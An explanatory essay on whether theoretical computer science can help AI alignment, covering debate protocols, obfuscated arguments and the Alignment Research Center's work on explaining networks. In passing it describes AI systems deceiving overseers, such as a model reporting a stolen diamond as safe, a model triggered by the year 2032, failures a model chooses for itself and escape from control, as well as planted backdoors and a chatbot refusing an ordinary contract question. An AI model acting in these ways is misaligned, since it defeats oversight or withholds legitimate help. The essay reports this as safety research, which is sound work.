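# Can theoretical computer science make substantive contributions to AI alignment?

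## The question, the concepts it needs and who holds which view

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system do what its developers and users intend, including where they cannot check its work. Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can solve and verify with limited time, memory or communication. Some researchers think it can help with alignment, but so far it has played a small part. Scott Aaronson, a theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, described recent progress in alignment as "almost entirely empirical" in an October 2025 talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*. Researchers try things and see what works, and he fears that methods with only that kind of support will fail once AI systems are much more capable than people.

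Companies train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers. This works when people can tell good answers from bad ones, but less well when the answer is a million lines of code or a scientific argument that would take an expert months to check. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for people to judge directly.

Tests on current models may also be a poor guide to later ones. Geoffrey Irving, until 2026 the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave two examples in an interview that year with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity. In about 2022, a team at DeepMind trained a chatbot, Sparrow, to answer factual questions without racist remarks, and then trained it on poetry. It still answered factual questions politely, but it readily wrote horrible racist poems. In the second example, a program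 that learns the board game Go by training against one opponent of fixed strength learns moves that beat that opponent, and then loses badly to a stronger one. Training a model against a human judge is similar, because the judge's strength is also fixed.

These are anecdotes, and the first concerns a weak model by today's standards. Irving's interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that more capable models would generalise better. Irving agreed that they might, but said he had recently asked a Claude model about his rental contract and it had refused to answer, apparently because it suspected a cyberattack. The examples show that good behaviour can fail to carry over to a new kind of task. It remains an open question whether it will fail to carry over to tasks beyond human ability, and nobody has data on those yet.

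### Concepts from complexity theory

Complexity theorists study how fast the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows as its input gets longer. A complexity class is a set of problems that a computer can solve, or whose answers it can check, within the same kind of limit on these resources. The class P, for instance, holds the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Putting names in alphabetical order is in P, since a list twice as long takes only a little over twice the work. Theorists roughly equate "polynomial" with "feasible". With exponential growth, by contrast, each extra item might double the work, and a few hundred items put the problem beyond any computer.

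NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a computer can check quickly, even if the proof is hard to find. Aaronson's example is the question of whether any input makes a given neural network output 1. Running the network once on such an input proves that the answer is "yes". Finding one may take an astronomically long search, because the problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no such input exists, which is the proof a developer would want if an output of 1 stood for some catastrophic act.

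PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a cap on the number of moves. A program can follow one line of play to its end, note the result, clear most of its memory and try the next line, so it never stores much more than a single game. It may still run for longer than the age of the universe. A short written proof that the first player can win also seems impossible, since a winning strategy has to include a reply to everything the opponent might do.

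An interactive proof gets round this by letting the checker ask questions. Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and a man she does not trust insists that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped. He can always tell if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and his chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is below one in a million. After twenty correct answers, she can be nearly certain that the colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference.

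In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other theorists' work, proved that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof (IP = PSPACE). A checker with modest computing power and a source of random numbers can therefore get a reliable answer about the board game from an untrustworthy player of unlimited skill. This resembles a person supervising a superhuman AI system, and Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's alignment team was most excited about this direction when it recruited him in 2022. But he points out that such theorems apply only to mathematically exact statements, and nobody has one for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". He suspects that writing one is most of the problem.

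A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, while an average-case guarantee holds for most inputs drawn from some distribution. For example, a common sorting method that splits a list around its first entry is fast on nearly all shuffled lists but slow on a list that is already in order. The difference hardly matters for sorting, but it can matter a great deal for AI systems, as UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the institute's list of open research problems, explains. Some proposed training methods come with a proof that the system is honest in all but a small fraction of cases. If that fraction is one in ten thousand, a million requests produce about a hundred failures. That would be tolerable in most settings, but in some a single error could do large-scale harm, for instance by letting a model copy itself out of its developer's control. The standard theory also treats the failures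 as random, whereas UK AISI's alignment team takes the worst case to be a model capable enough to choose which inputs it fails on.

### What would count as a contribution

A substantive contribution should change what developers do with real AI systems, or what they can reasonably believe about them. A theorem about an idealised system is easy to produce and may do neither.

A training protocol with a proved property would count as a substantive contribution if the proof's assumptions were close enough to practice. Resolution, the nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026, describes the usual target as an asymptotic guarantee that, with enough training time and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level. Such guarantees exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not intend to prove them there. It plans to make assumptions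 about the training process, prove guarantees from them, and then make real training fit the assumptions as closely as it can.

Theorists might also supply a method for predicting a network's behaviour from its weights (the numbers adjusted during training), or a tool that a company uses, such as a hidden statistical mark in a chatbot's text. They might prove that some goal is impossible to achieve, which would save people from pursuing it.

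*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a result of this last kind. Aran Nayebi, of Carnegie Mellon University, models alignment as agreement: N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages until, with high probability, their estimates on each of M objectives differ by at most ε. He proves that in some cases any method of communicating needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and cooperative and have unlimited computing power. Real agents are less rational and cooperative and have limited computing power, so he reads the bound as a barrier to aligning AI systems with very many values at once.

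The bound is milder than it sounds. For two agents, a thousand values and a tolerance of one in a thousand, it is about 40,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, or roughly two pages of text. It becomes prohibitive only when the number of distinct values or agents is astronomical. The dependence on N, the number of agents, is also less well supported than the dependence on M, the number of values. In the paper's first version, the proof counts bits separately for every pair of agents, but in its example the agents only have to agree on a sum, and a go-between who collected the numbers and sent back the total could use far fewer bits. The number of messages that Nayebi's own protocol may need could matter more in practice. It grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the task, and a task with a hundred yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ of those. That figure is an upper limit for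 one protocol, though, and does not rule out a better one.

### Who holds which view

The debate theorists draw most directly on interactive proofs. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems should argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, and Jonah Brown-Cohen led the work on two later versions, in 2023 and 2025. They hope to show that honest argument wins under stated conditions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving presented theory as one way to study systems that do not exist yet. Nobody can run experiments on a superintelligent model, he said, but researchers can describe one mathematically and ask which training methods would still work. He acknowledged that no method in current use has been proved to work at scale, even in a toy setting. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, which makes the institute's case for this research, also concedes that every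 existing debate protocol falls short in some way.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, aims to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does, well enough to estimate its behaviour without simply running it on many examples. Paul Christiano founded ARC, and Jacob Hilton is among the researchers who have developed its programme. They focus on what anyone can learn about an AI system by examining its internals, more than on how a judge should cross-examine it.

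Aaronson expects less, and says that after several years of looking he has no systematic answer to what theorists can do for alignment, only a collection of separate problems where their way of thinking has helped or plausibly could. The abstract of a later Stony Brook University lecture, *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment*, lists watermarks, the study of networks' inner workings, and guarantees about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. He is more hopeful about some of these than others, but each could succeed without a general theory of alignment.

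Many other researchers, especially at AI companies, expect most progress to come from experiments. According to Irving, the leading companies plan to train good character into their models, use those models to help supervise stronger ones, and monitor everything closely. He remembers Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, arguing in 2018 or 2019 that a model trained on good behaviour would generalise to more good behaviour as it grew. Irving disagreed then and still does, although he grants that the companies' mixture of methods could work. He thinks they neglect theory because experiments have long worked well for them, which is a fairly good reason.

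The two camps are closer on method than this suggests. Resolution plans many experiments, and AISI's alignment team expects to combine mathematical guarantees with other evidence when arguing that a system is safe. The camps disagree mainly about how well results from today's models will apply to future ones, and whether anyone can define the important properties precisely enough to prove things about them.

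### Institutions and money

Until recently, very few people held paid positions to work on any of this. AISI's alignment team changed that with the Alignment Project, a grant fund launched in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. It announced the first 60 grants in February 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and total funding of £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the same total, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Resolution's launch statement rounds the total up to £30 million.

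Only part of this money goes to theoretical computer science. The grants also cover economics, cognitive science and other fields, and one of the three projects AISI singled out concerns the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. The government promised a second round for summer 2026, but UK AISI later told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

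Irving left AISI in 2026 for family reasons and started Resolution, first named Sequent, with colleagues from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Resolution's only initial backer is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is given outright and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on Resolution's need for computing power. Coefficient Giving also funds Aaronson's group at UT Austin through a three-year grant, so the new money reflects one funder's judgement more than a broad change of opinion.

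Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and plans to rely heavily on automation. AI systems have become good at mathematics, and a computer can check a proof but not a vague claim about safety, so theory may now speed up more than experimental work does. The founders admit that the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions, and that current models are worse at this than the best people. They also say that no existing theory nonprofit has yet affected how companies build their largest models. This claim supports their case for a new organisation, but it is still a striking admission from people who have spent years in the field.

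Academic theorists have begun to organise as well. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner and co-inventor of zero-knowledge proofs, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. She has also founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to do so. RESI takes cryptography as its model. Cryptographers used to patch codes after attackers broke them, until researchers defined security exactly and built schemes that met the definition under stated assumptions. RESI's founders argue that testing can find failures but cannot establish that whole classes of them are absent. The comparison with cryptography is good but limited, because cryptographers had the advantage of knowing fairly well what information they needed to protect. RESI has yet to settle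 the topics and leaders of its working groups.

Interest among theorists in general is recent. In June 2026, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's main conferences, held a workshop over three days called *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI*. The workshop's organisers acknowledged that generative AI had advanced largely without their community's ideas, but pointed to practical tools that had come out of cryptography, statistics and the theory of voting.

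## The case from interactive proofs: debate between AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems, usually named Alice and Bob, to win a game called debate. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie.

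In one example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison of the two places would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees only one path through it. But if both debaters always make their best available point, whoever wins on that path would also win if the judge could consider the whole tree.

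### Why a debate can settle more than a proof

Irving and colleagues formalized this by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. If only Alice speaks, she can offer a proof for the judge to check, which settles questions in NP, those of the form "there is a proof that the judge would accept". If Bob can reply, the debate can settle questions of the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, the judge would accept". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every".

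In a simple game, two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The claim that the first player can force a win means that there is a first move such that, for every reply, some third move takes the last counter. Alice defends this claim by playing first against Bob. She takes one counter, Bob takes one or two of the remaining three, and Alice takes the rest. With a pile of three, the claim is false, and Bob can win whatever Alice does first. The judge only has to check that the moves were legal and see who took the last counter.

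A judge could list every line of play in such a small game. A long game has too many to list, but a debate about it still lasts only as long as one game. Irving and colleagues prove that if the number of turns can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, a debate between perfect players can solve every problem in PSPACE.

This also works for questions that do not look like games, such as how many primes there are below a billion. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after about 30 rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge checks.

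The judge needs to read only part of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it. For a computation of a billion steps, the judge reads about 33 bits.

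All these results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half Alice got wrong, and for numbers of a thousand bits the best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps. They described the complexity results as analogies and did not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. A reader of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a survey of similar results, went further, arguing that no physical machine can play such games perfectly, so proofs about perfect play establish nothing about the machines people will build. Another replied that it is still useful to know what a method would do at its best. This defence is reasonable if weaker debaters' mistakes favour neither side.

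### Obfuscated arguments

Experiments with people suggested that the shortfall favours the dishonest debater. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions in which people played both debaters and the judge. Dishonest debaters could dodge questions or reinterpret their earlier statements, so the researchers added rules against both. One rule let a debater question a copy of the opponent that had been saved earlier in the debate and did not know what had been said since. But they found no remedy for the obfuscated argument, a false argument split into steps so that nobody in the debate can feasibly find the faulty step.

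Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that it is not prime. The dishonest debater still claims that it is prime, arguing that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these steps must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to identify which one, and to keep doing so as the dishonest debater divides the range further.

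The judge sees one debater claim that a long argument is sound and the other claim that it has a mistake somewhere. A debater can raise the same objection to a sound argument, and a spot check will nearly always find a correct step in either case. Barnes and Christiano granted that a judge could learn to distrust the factoring example, since factoring is known to be hard. The physics arguments had no such warning sign, and as far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every question they had studied.

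They also gave a recipe for the dishonest debater, who picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to prove anything. People built these examples by hand, so they show that such arguments exist for ordinary questions, but not how often a trained AI system would find them.

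Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have only ordinary computing power, the judge can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA, a version of NP in which the checker can use randomness. On that view, debate can answer roughly the same questions that a patient judge could answer by checking a written proof.

### Repairs and their prices

Debate can still save a patient judge time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models a person's judgement as a "human-judgement oracle" that correctly answers simple questions from anyone in the debate. Alice writes out her entire reasoning and predicts what a person would say wherever a step calls for judgement. Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question.

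Suppose the task is to review research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice predicts, for every study, whether an expert would find clear flaws in its methods, and a person examines only the study that Bob disputes. If experts vary in their answers, Alice predicts a probability and the judge asks several times, but the number of questions does not grow with the length of the review. The honest debater needs little more computation than the review takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The team also used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to check the version with varying answers.

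Obfuscation fails in this protocol because Alice has to write down every step, and Bob has time to check them all. But writing down every step can take a lot of computation. In a companion post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that an AI system may reach an answer by shortcuts it learned in training, which no person could judge. The version in steps that a person could judge may be far longer. If it squares the number of steps, a million becomes a trillion, and the guarantee is useless in practice.

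To avoid writing everything out, the debaters have to go back to splitting a claim into sub-claims and examining only one. In *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Bob no longer has to find the flaw and only estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Alice chooses which sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right. The protocol measures Bob's error by comparing his estimate with the ones he gives in the next round or, in the last round, with a person's verdict.

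Suppose Alice splits a claim into ten sub-claims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says each is 90 per cent likely to be true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, and if she does the same at the next level, it is off by about 0.01. She gains almost nothing from a flaw that nobody can find, whereas in the 2018 game the same flaw would probably have won her the debate. Bob needs more computation than Alice to produce estimates that she cannot distinguish from the truth. The bound on his computation contains a factor of 2³ᵠ for q sub-claims, which is about a billion for ten, so each split has to be small.

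Bob can also attack an honest argument by spreading small doubts across its steps, so the protocol needs arguments that are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ times ε whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. A proof that needs all of its hundred steps has a ρ of 100, so a one per cent doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the result. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, she loses. Erring towards rejection is safer, but it rules out much of mathematics and any other field that depends on long chains of reasoning. The suggested remedy is to have computers check mathematical sub-claims and to keep debate for questions that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence.

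The main theorem of the first version was wrong. In the July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues explain that the problem was the definition of stability, which limited changes in conditional probabilities (the chance that a sub-claim is true given the answers to others). The corrected definition, given above, limits changes in marginal probabilities (the chance that each sub-claim is true, taken alone). It allows errors in different sub-claims to occur together in any pattern. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the mistake, and became co-authors. The theorem holds under the new definition.

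The guarantee still had two weaknesses. It held on average over many questions, so a small fraction of the answers could be wrong. It also assumed that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then adapts to it, and Bob's honest strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

### Sensitive arguments and the limit on debate

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then removed both weaknesses with a new protocol. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine that Alice has written a research paper and must defend one of its assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of the papers meet both conditions. If the assumption is false by this standard, at most half of them do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of the total. Bob picks a paper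 at random from her two thirds and has at least a 1/4 chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of catching her.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support it. A single false entry among the 50 would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The new protocol rules out such arguments: if Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, Alice loses at once.

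Bob uses a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which works for any rule that combines sub-claims into a conclusion. He gives each sub-claim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. He chooses the weights with the smallest possible sum, and that sum is the sensitivity, ρ. If the conclusion is wrong and he picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight, he hits a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. When Alice claims 66 papers out of 99, at least 17 of those claims must be false to overturn the majority, so each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is just under 4. When she claims 50, each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

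The difference grows quickly with depth. If every claim splits into 99 sub-claims, three levels deep, there are 99³ = 970,299 final questions. One run of the protocol follows a single path and, with a sensitivity of 4 at each level, catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 64 (4³). It takes about 290 runs to catch a false claim with 99 per cent probability. Each run ends in one human judgement, so checking every final question would still take more than 3,000 times as many judgements. With 50-of-99 majorities at every level, the minimum probability of catching a false claim in one run would fall to 1 in 125,000 (50³).

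Bob only has to understand how the argument fits together, and never has to know which sub-claim is false. On every individual question, each debater's best strategy is to be honest, whatever the other does. The protocol still covers exactly the same problems as the prover-estimator version, because fractional block sensitivity is equivalent to stability.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better without a new kind of assumption. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split and there are d levels, any method that reliably detects a false claim needs on the order of ρᵈ queries to human judgement. For a sensitivity of 4, three levels and a checker that is right nine times in ten, the minimum is about 51 queries. With fewer, there is always some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion but that the checker will probably never ask about. The count includes Bob's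 predictions of what a person would say, so the minimum applies to the debaters' total work, even if people answer very few of the questions.

The proof assumes that the final questions are all different and that human judgement is a black box, which the debaters can question but not look inside. All earlier theory of debate also treated human judgement as a black box. Handling more sensitive arguments efficiently would therefore mean dropping that assumption and using some known structure in how people judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, does something like this, according to Li and colleagues. Its method needs only one AI system and no opponent. It works if the conclusion survives errors in a small fraction of the oracle's answers, which is close to stability, or if those answers follow a simple algebraic rule. Human judgements seem unlikely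 to follow such a rule.

### Can human judgement replace a formal definition?

There remains the objection from Aaronson, whose grant supported Li's work, that theorems such as IP = PSPACE need an exact statement to verify.

Debate theorists accept that Aaronson's objection applies to IP = PSPACE itself, because the theorem's proof works on the exact code of the procedure that checks an answer, and no such code exists for a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that the theorem is false when the checking procedure includes a black box, and that making two systems compete is a way to recover efficient checking. Debate theorists answer the objection by treating human judgment as an oracle that the protocol can consult. Nobody has to define a "clear methodological flaw", because the protocol asks a person whether a given study has one. The debate verifies that a person who worked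 through the whole argument step by step would have accepted it.

This answer is convincing for tasks like the caffeine review. It is less convincing for a question such as whether an AI system will behave well once it is more capable than its judges, because somebody still has to break that question into parts that people can answer correctly. The theorems assume that such a breakdown exists. They also assume that the oracle is right, so *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists reliable human input as a separate assumption.

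Random mistakes do little harm because the judge can ask several people or ask again, but this does not fix systematic mistakes. Suppose 66 papers rely on the same flawed survey and experts do not recognise the flaw. Bob may pick one of these papers in every run, but the expert will approve it every time, so his chance of catching Alice falls from 1 in 4 to zero. Stability does not help, because it protects a conclusion against a few wrong sub-claims, and here most of them share the same error. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published in May 2026, makes the related criticism that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

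There is some evidence that human bias matters in practice. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which a simple oversight protocol had seemed to help people judge AI answers. They found that the judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not. That advantage will shrink as models improve. The protocol was simpler than the debates described here, so the result is better evidence about the judges than about debate.

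Irving proposed a partial fix in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). It assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but no one knows which ones. Bob may overrule the human answer on up to that fraction, so Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold if those answers were wrong. This works for debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving was unsure how much of it would hold for weaker ones.

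The fraction of questions people get wrong also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on only one per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters might learn to steer most debates into that one per cent. Counting only the questions that debates reach avoids this problem, but then the error rate is an assumption about strange questions that nobody has studied. A commenter raised the opposite worry, that the answers relevant to any single claim may be such a tiny fraction of all possible answers that Bob could overrule every one of them and Alice could never win.

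Another commenter asked how to measure ε without an independent source of correct answers. One suggestion in reply was to give a sample of the questions to larger teams of experts with more time. The other was to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. This second method would base the safety margin on how large ε can be while the system still makes useful progress, with no direct evidence that the margin covers judges' mistakes.

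## The case from mathematical explanation: the Alignment Research Center's programme

A debate can be no better than its judge, which is one reason to look inside the AI system as well. In a 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report the information it holds even where people would believe something else. In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The system may hold the information that the diamond is gone, but people who see only the camera's view will reward it for saying that the diamond is safe. The researchers played two roles, with one side proposing a training method and the other looking for any conceivable situation, however unlikely, in which it would fail. No method clearly survived, and ARC turned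 to its current search for mathematical explanations.

### Estimating failures that are too rare to sample

Mathematicians often treat two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) wanted to make this habit precise. For example, one whole number in six is divisible by 6 and one in ten is divisible by 10, so a first guess is that one in sixty is divisible by both. The right answer is one in thirty, because both groups contain only even numbers. Among even numbers, a third are divisible by 6 and a fifth by 10, so one in fifteen even numbers is divisible by both, which is one in thirty of all whole numbers.

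ARC calls a reasoned estimate of this kind a heuristic argument. Unlike a proof, it may change when someone notices a new connection. Christiano and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could accept sound heuristic arguments without also accepting spurious ones, and left that as their main open problem.

The programme's application to AI safety is estimating how often a model will do something catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a simple plan in which a second AI system flags catastrophic outputs and developers train the model to make flags less likely. To do this, they need to know how likely a flag is, which they usually estimate by running the model on random inputs and counting the flags.

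Suppose a catastrophe happens when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and a developer would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see one. Estimating each condition's probability separately takes about a million samples, or three million in all. Multiplying the three estimates gives the right answer only because the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. An estimate therefore has to account for how the parts of the network are connected.

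A probability of 10⁻¹⁸ can matter because it can rise sharply when the inputs change. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might notice a mistake, such as an implausible president. With a good estimator, testers could fill in the doubtful details at random, so that a tiny fraction of the newspapers would be convincing, and use the model's internals to estimate how likely a newspaper is to pass all the model's checks at once.

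ARC's early experiments on this were only partly encouraging. Hilton and Gabriel Wu took language models with one to four layers and, for each model, chose a word that it would rank first with a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had to estimate that probability using about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method that used the model's internals split the activity in the final layer into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, as if they were independent. It did better than plain sampling but worse than two other methods, which searched for inputs likely to produce the word and then corrected for the bias this introduced. ARC then moved to simpler networks and more theory.

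### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's programme depends on explanations existing. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence appears in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The center's 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* states a version of this idea as a precise conjecture.

In the form of the conjecture that Aaronson discusses, a neural network takes 2n bits as input and produces n numbers. The bad outcome is that all n numbers are negative. If the signs behave like coin tosses, each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing it. There are 2²ⁿ inputs, so about 2ⁿ of them should do so. With n equal to 10, that is about a thousand inputs out of a million, and the chance that there are none is below one in 10⁴⁴⁴. The conjecture is that if a network has no such inputs, there is a short explanation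 why.

More exactly, the conjecture is that there is a fast checking algorithm that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation. The checker would accept some reasonably short explanation for every circuit with no bad inputs, but would accept no explanation for 99 per cent of random circuits. An explanation is weaker than a proof, because the checker may accept some circuits that have bad inputs. If the figure were 100 per cent, the conjecture would imply that every true statement of the form "no input does this" has a short proof, which most complexity theorists doubt.

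ARC first tried to state the conjecture for circuits that output 1 on every input, but a checker could test those on a few random inputs without an explanation. Ordinary random circuits also tend to give the same output whatever the input, so there is often no coincidence to explain. ARC therefore stated the conjecture for reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. These behave much more like random functions, though they do not closely resemble neural networks.

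In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) worked out when the question makes sense for random neural networks. They tracked how similar a network's responses to two inputs are at each layer. A common design uses the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. By their formula, the correlation between two uncorrelated inputs rises to about 0.32 after one ReLU and 0.49 after two, and keeps rising towards 1. A deep network of this kind therefore responds to almost every input in nearly the same way.

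This happens because ReLU's average output is above zero. If the network subtracts that average, about 0.4, a correlation of 0 stays at 0 and a small correlation shrinks by about a quarter at each layer. Dunbar and Aaronson show that outputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The result relies on an approximation and assumes networks exponentially wider than they are deep, and it leaves the conjecture open.

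Aaronson doubts the conjecture because he suspects that when a network avoids every bad output, the reason will usually be inscrutable. ARC has said that a refutation might make it lose faith in explaining neural networks and change direction. It suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, since nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure luck. Even without a proof, researchers might find a checker that seems to work.

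### What computational hardness rules out

Even if short explanations exist, finding them may be infeasible. Deciding whether any input makes a network output 1 is NP-hard, so no fast method will work for every network unless P equals NP. People can also use cryptography to hide structure on purpose. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble any program so that nobody can feasibly tell which of several equivalent programs they started with. Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that, for some kinds of model, someone could plant a backdoor that no feasible inspection would detect, although other researchers have since raised technical problems with the paper.

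These worst-case results show that no method can read every possible network from its weights alone, but they do not show that ordinary training produces unreadable networks. ARC still wants a method that would work if training did produce one. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) proposes watching the whole of training and recording each piece of structure as it appears, before later steps can obscure it.

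The record only has to let an algorithm estimate the network's behaviour, so it could be as large and unreadable as the network itself. This is the main difference from most interpretability research, which looks for partial explanations that people can understand. If making the record took as long as training the network, the cost of training would double, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

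A compact record may not be enough. Eric Neyman of ARC has asked a general version of the question: if training uses far more data than the finished model can hold, is there always a digest, about as long as the model, that can be used to answer the same questions as the full data? Aaronson has a possible counterexample based on RSA encryption. A short digest exists in his example, but nobody knows how to compute it without factoring a very large number. No real training run looks like this, but the example suggests that ARC will have to use some special feature of how networks learn.

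### Matching sampling, and the first result

Since 2025, ARC has organised its work around the "matching sampling principle". The principle is that, for any network, a suitable explanation would allow an algorithm to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling could in the same time. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size. An explanation could meet these conditions by just stating the answer, so ARC requires the algorithm to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

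The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", a term for which ARC has no formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic algorithm never assumes that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but the network outputs 1 on all of the first hundred inputs tried. A sampling method would estimate the average at about 1. A mechanistic algorithm would count those hundred outputs as 1 and keep the estimate of 0 for all other inputs, unless the explanation gives a reason to expect more 1s.

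The principle would be trivial without this requirement, since sampling matches itself. But the requirement also means that nobody can yet prove or refute the principle in general. ARC's researchers say they agree well enough on what counts as mechanistic to guide their work, and they can still test particular algorithms against sampling.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, passed such a test for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of neural network, with random weights. Their algorithm starts with a description of the possible inputs, which follow a bell curve, and works out how each layer changes that description, without ever running the network on an input. The simplest version tracks the average activity of each neuron and the total variance. More detailed versions track how pairs of neurons,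 and then larger groups, vary together. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many weakly related signals, so its activity is close to a bell curve and a few such statistics describe it well.

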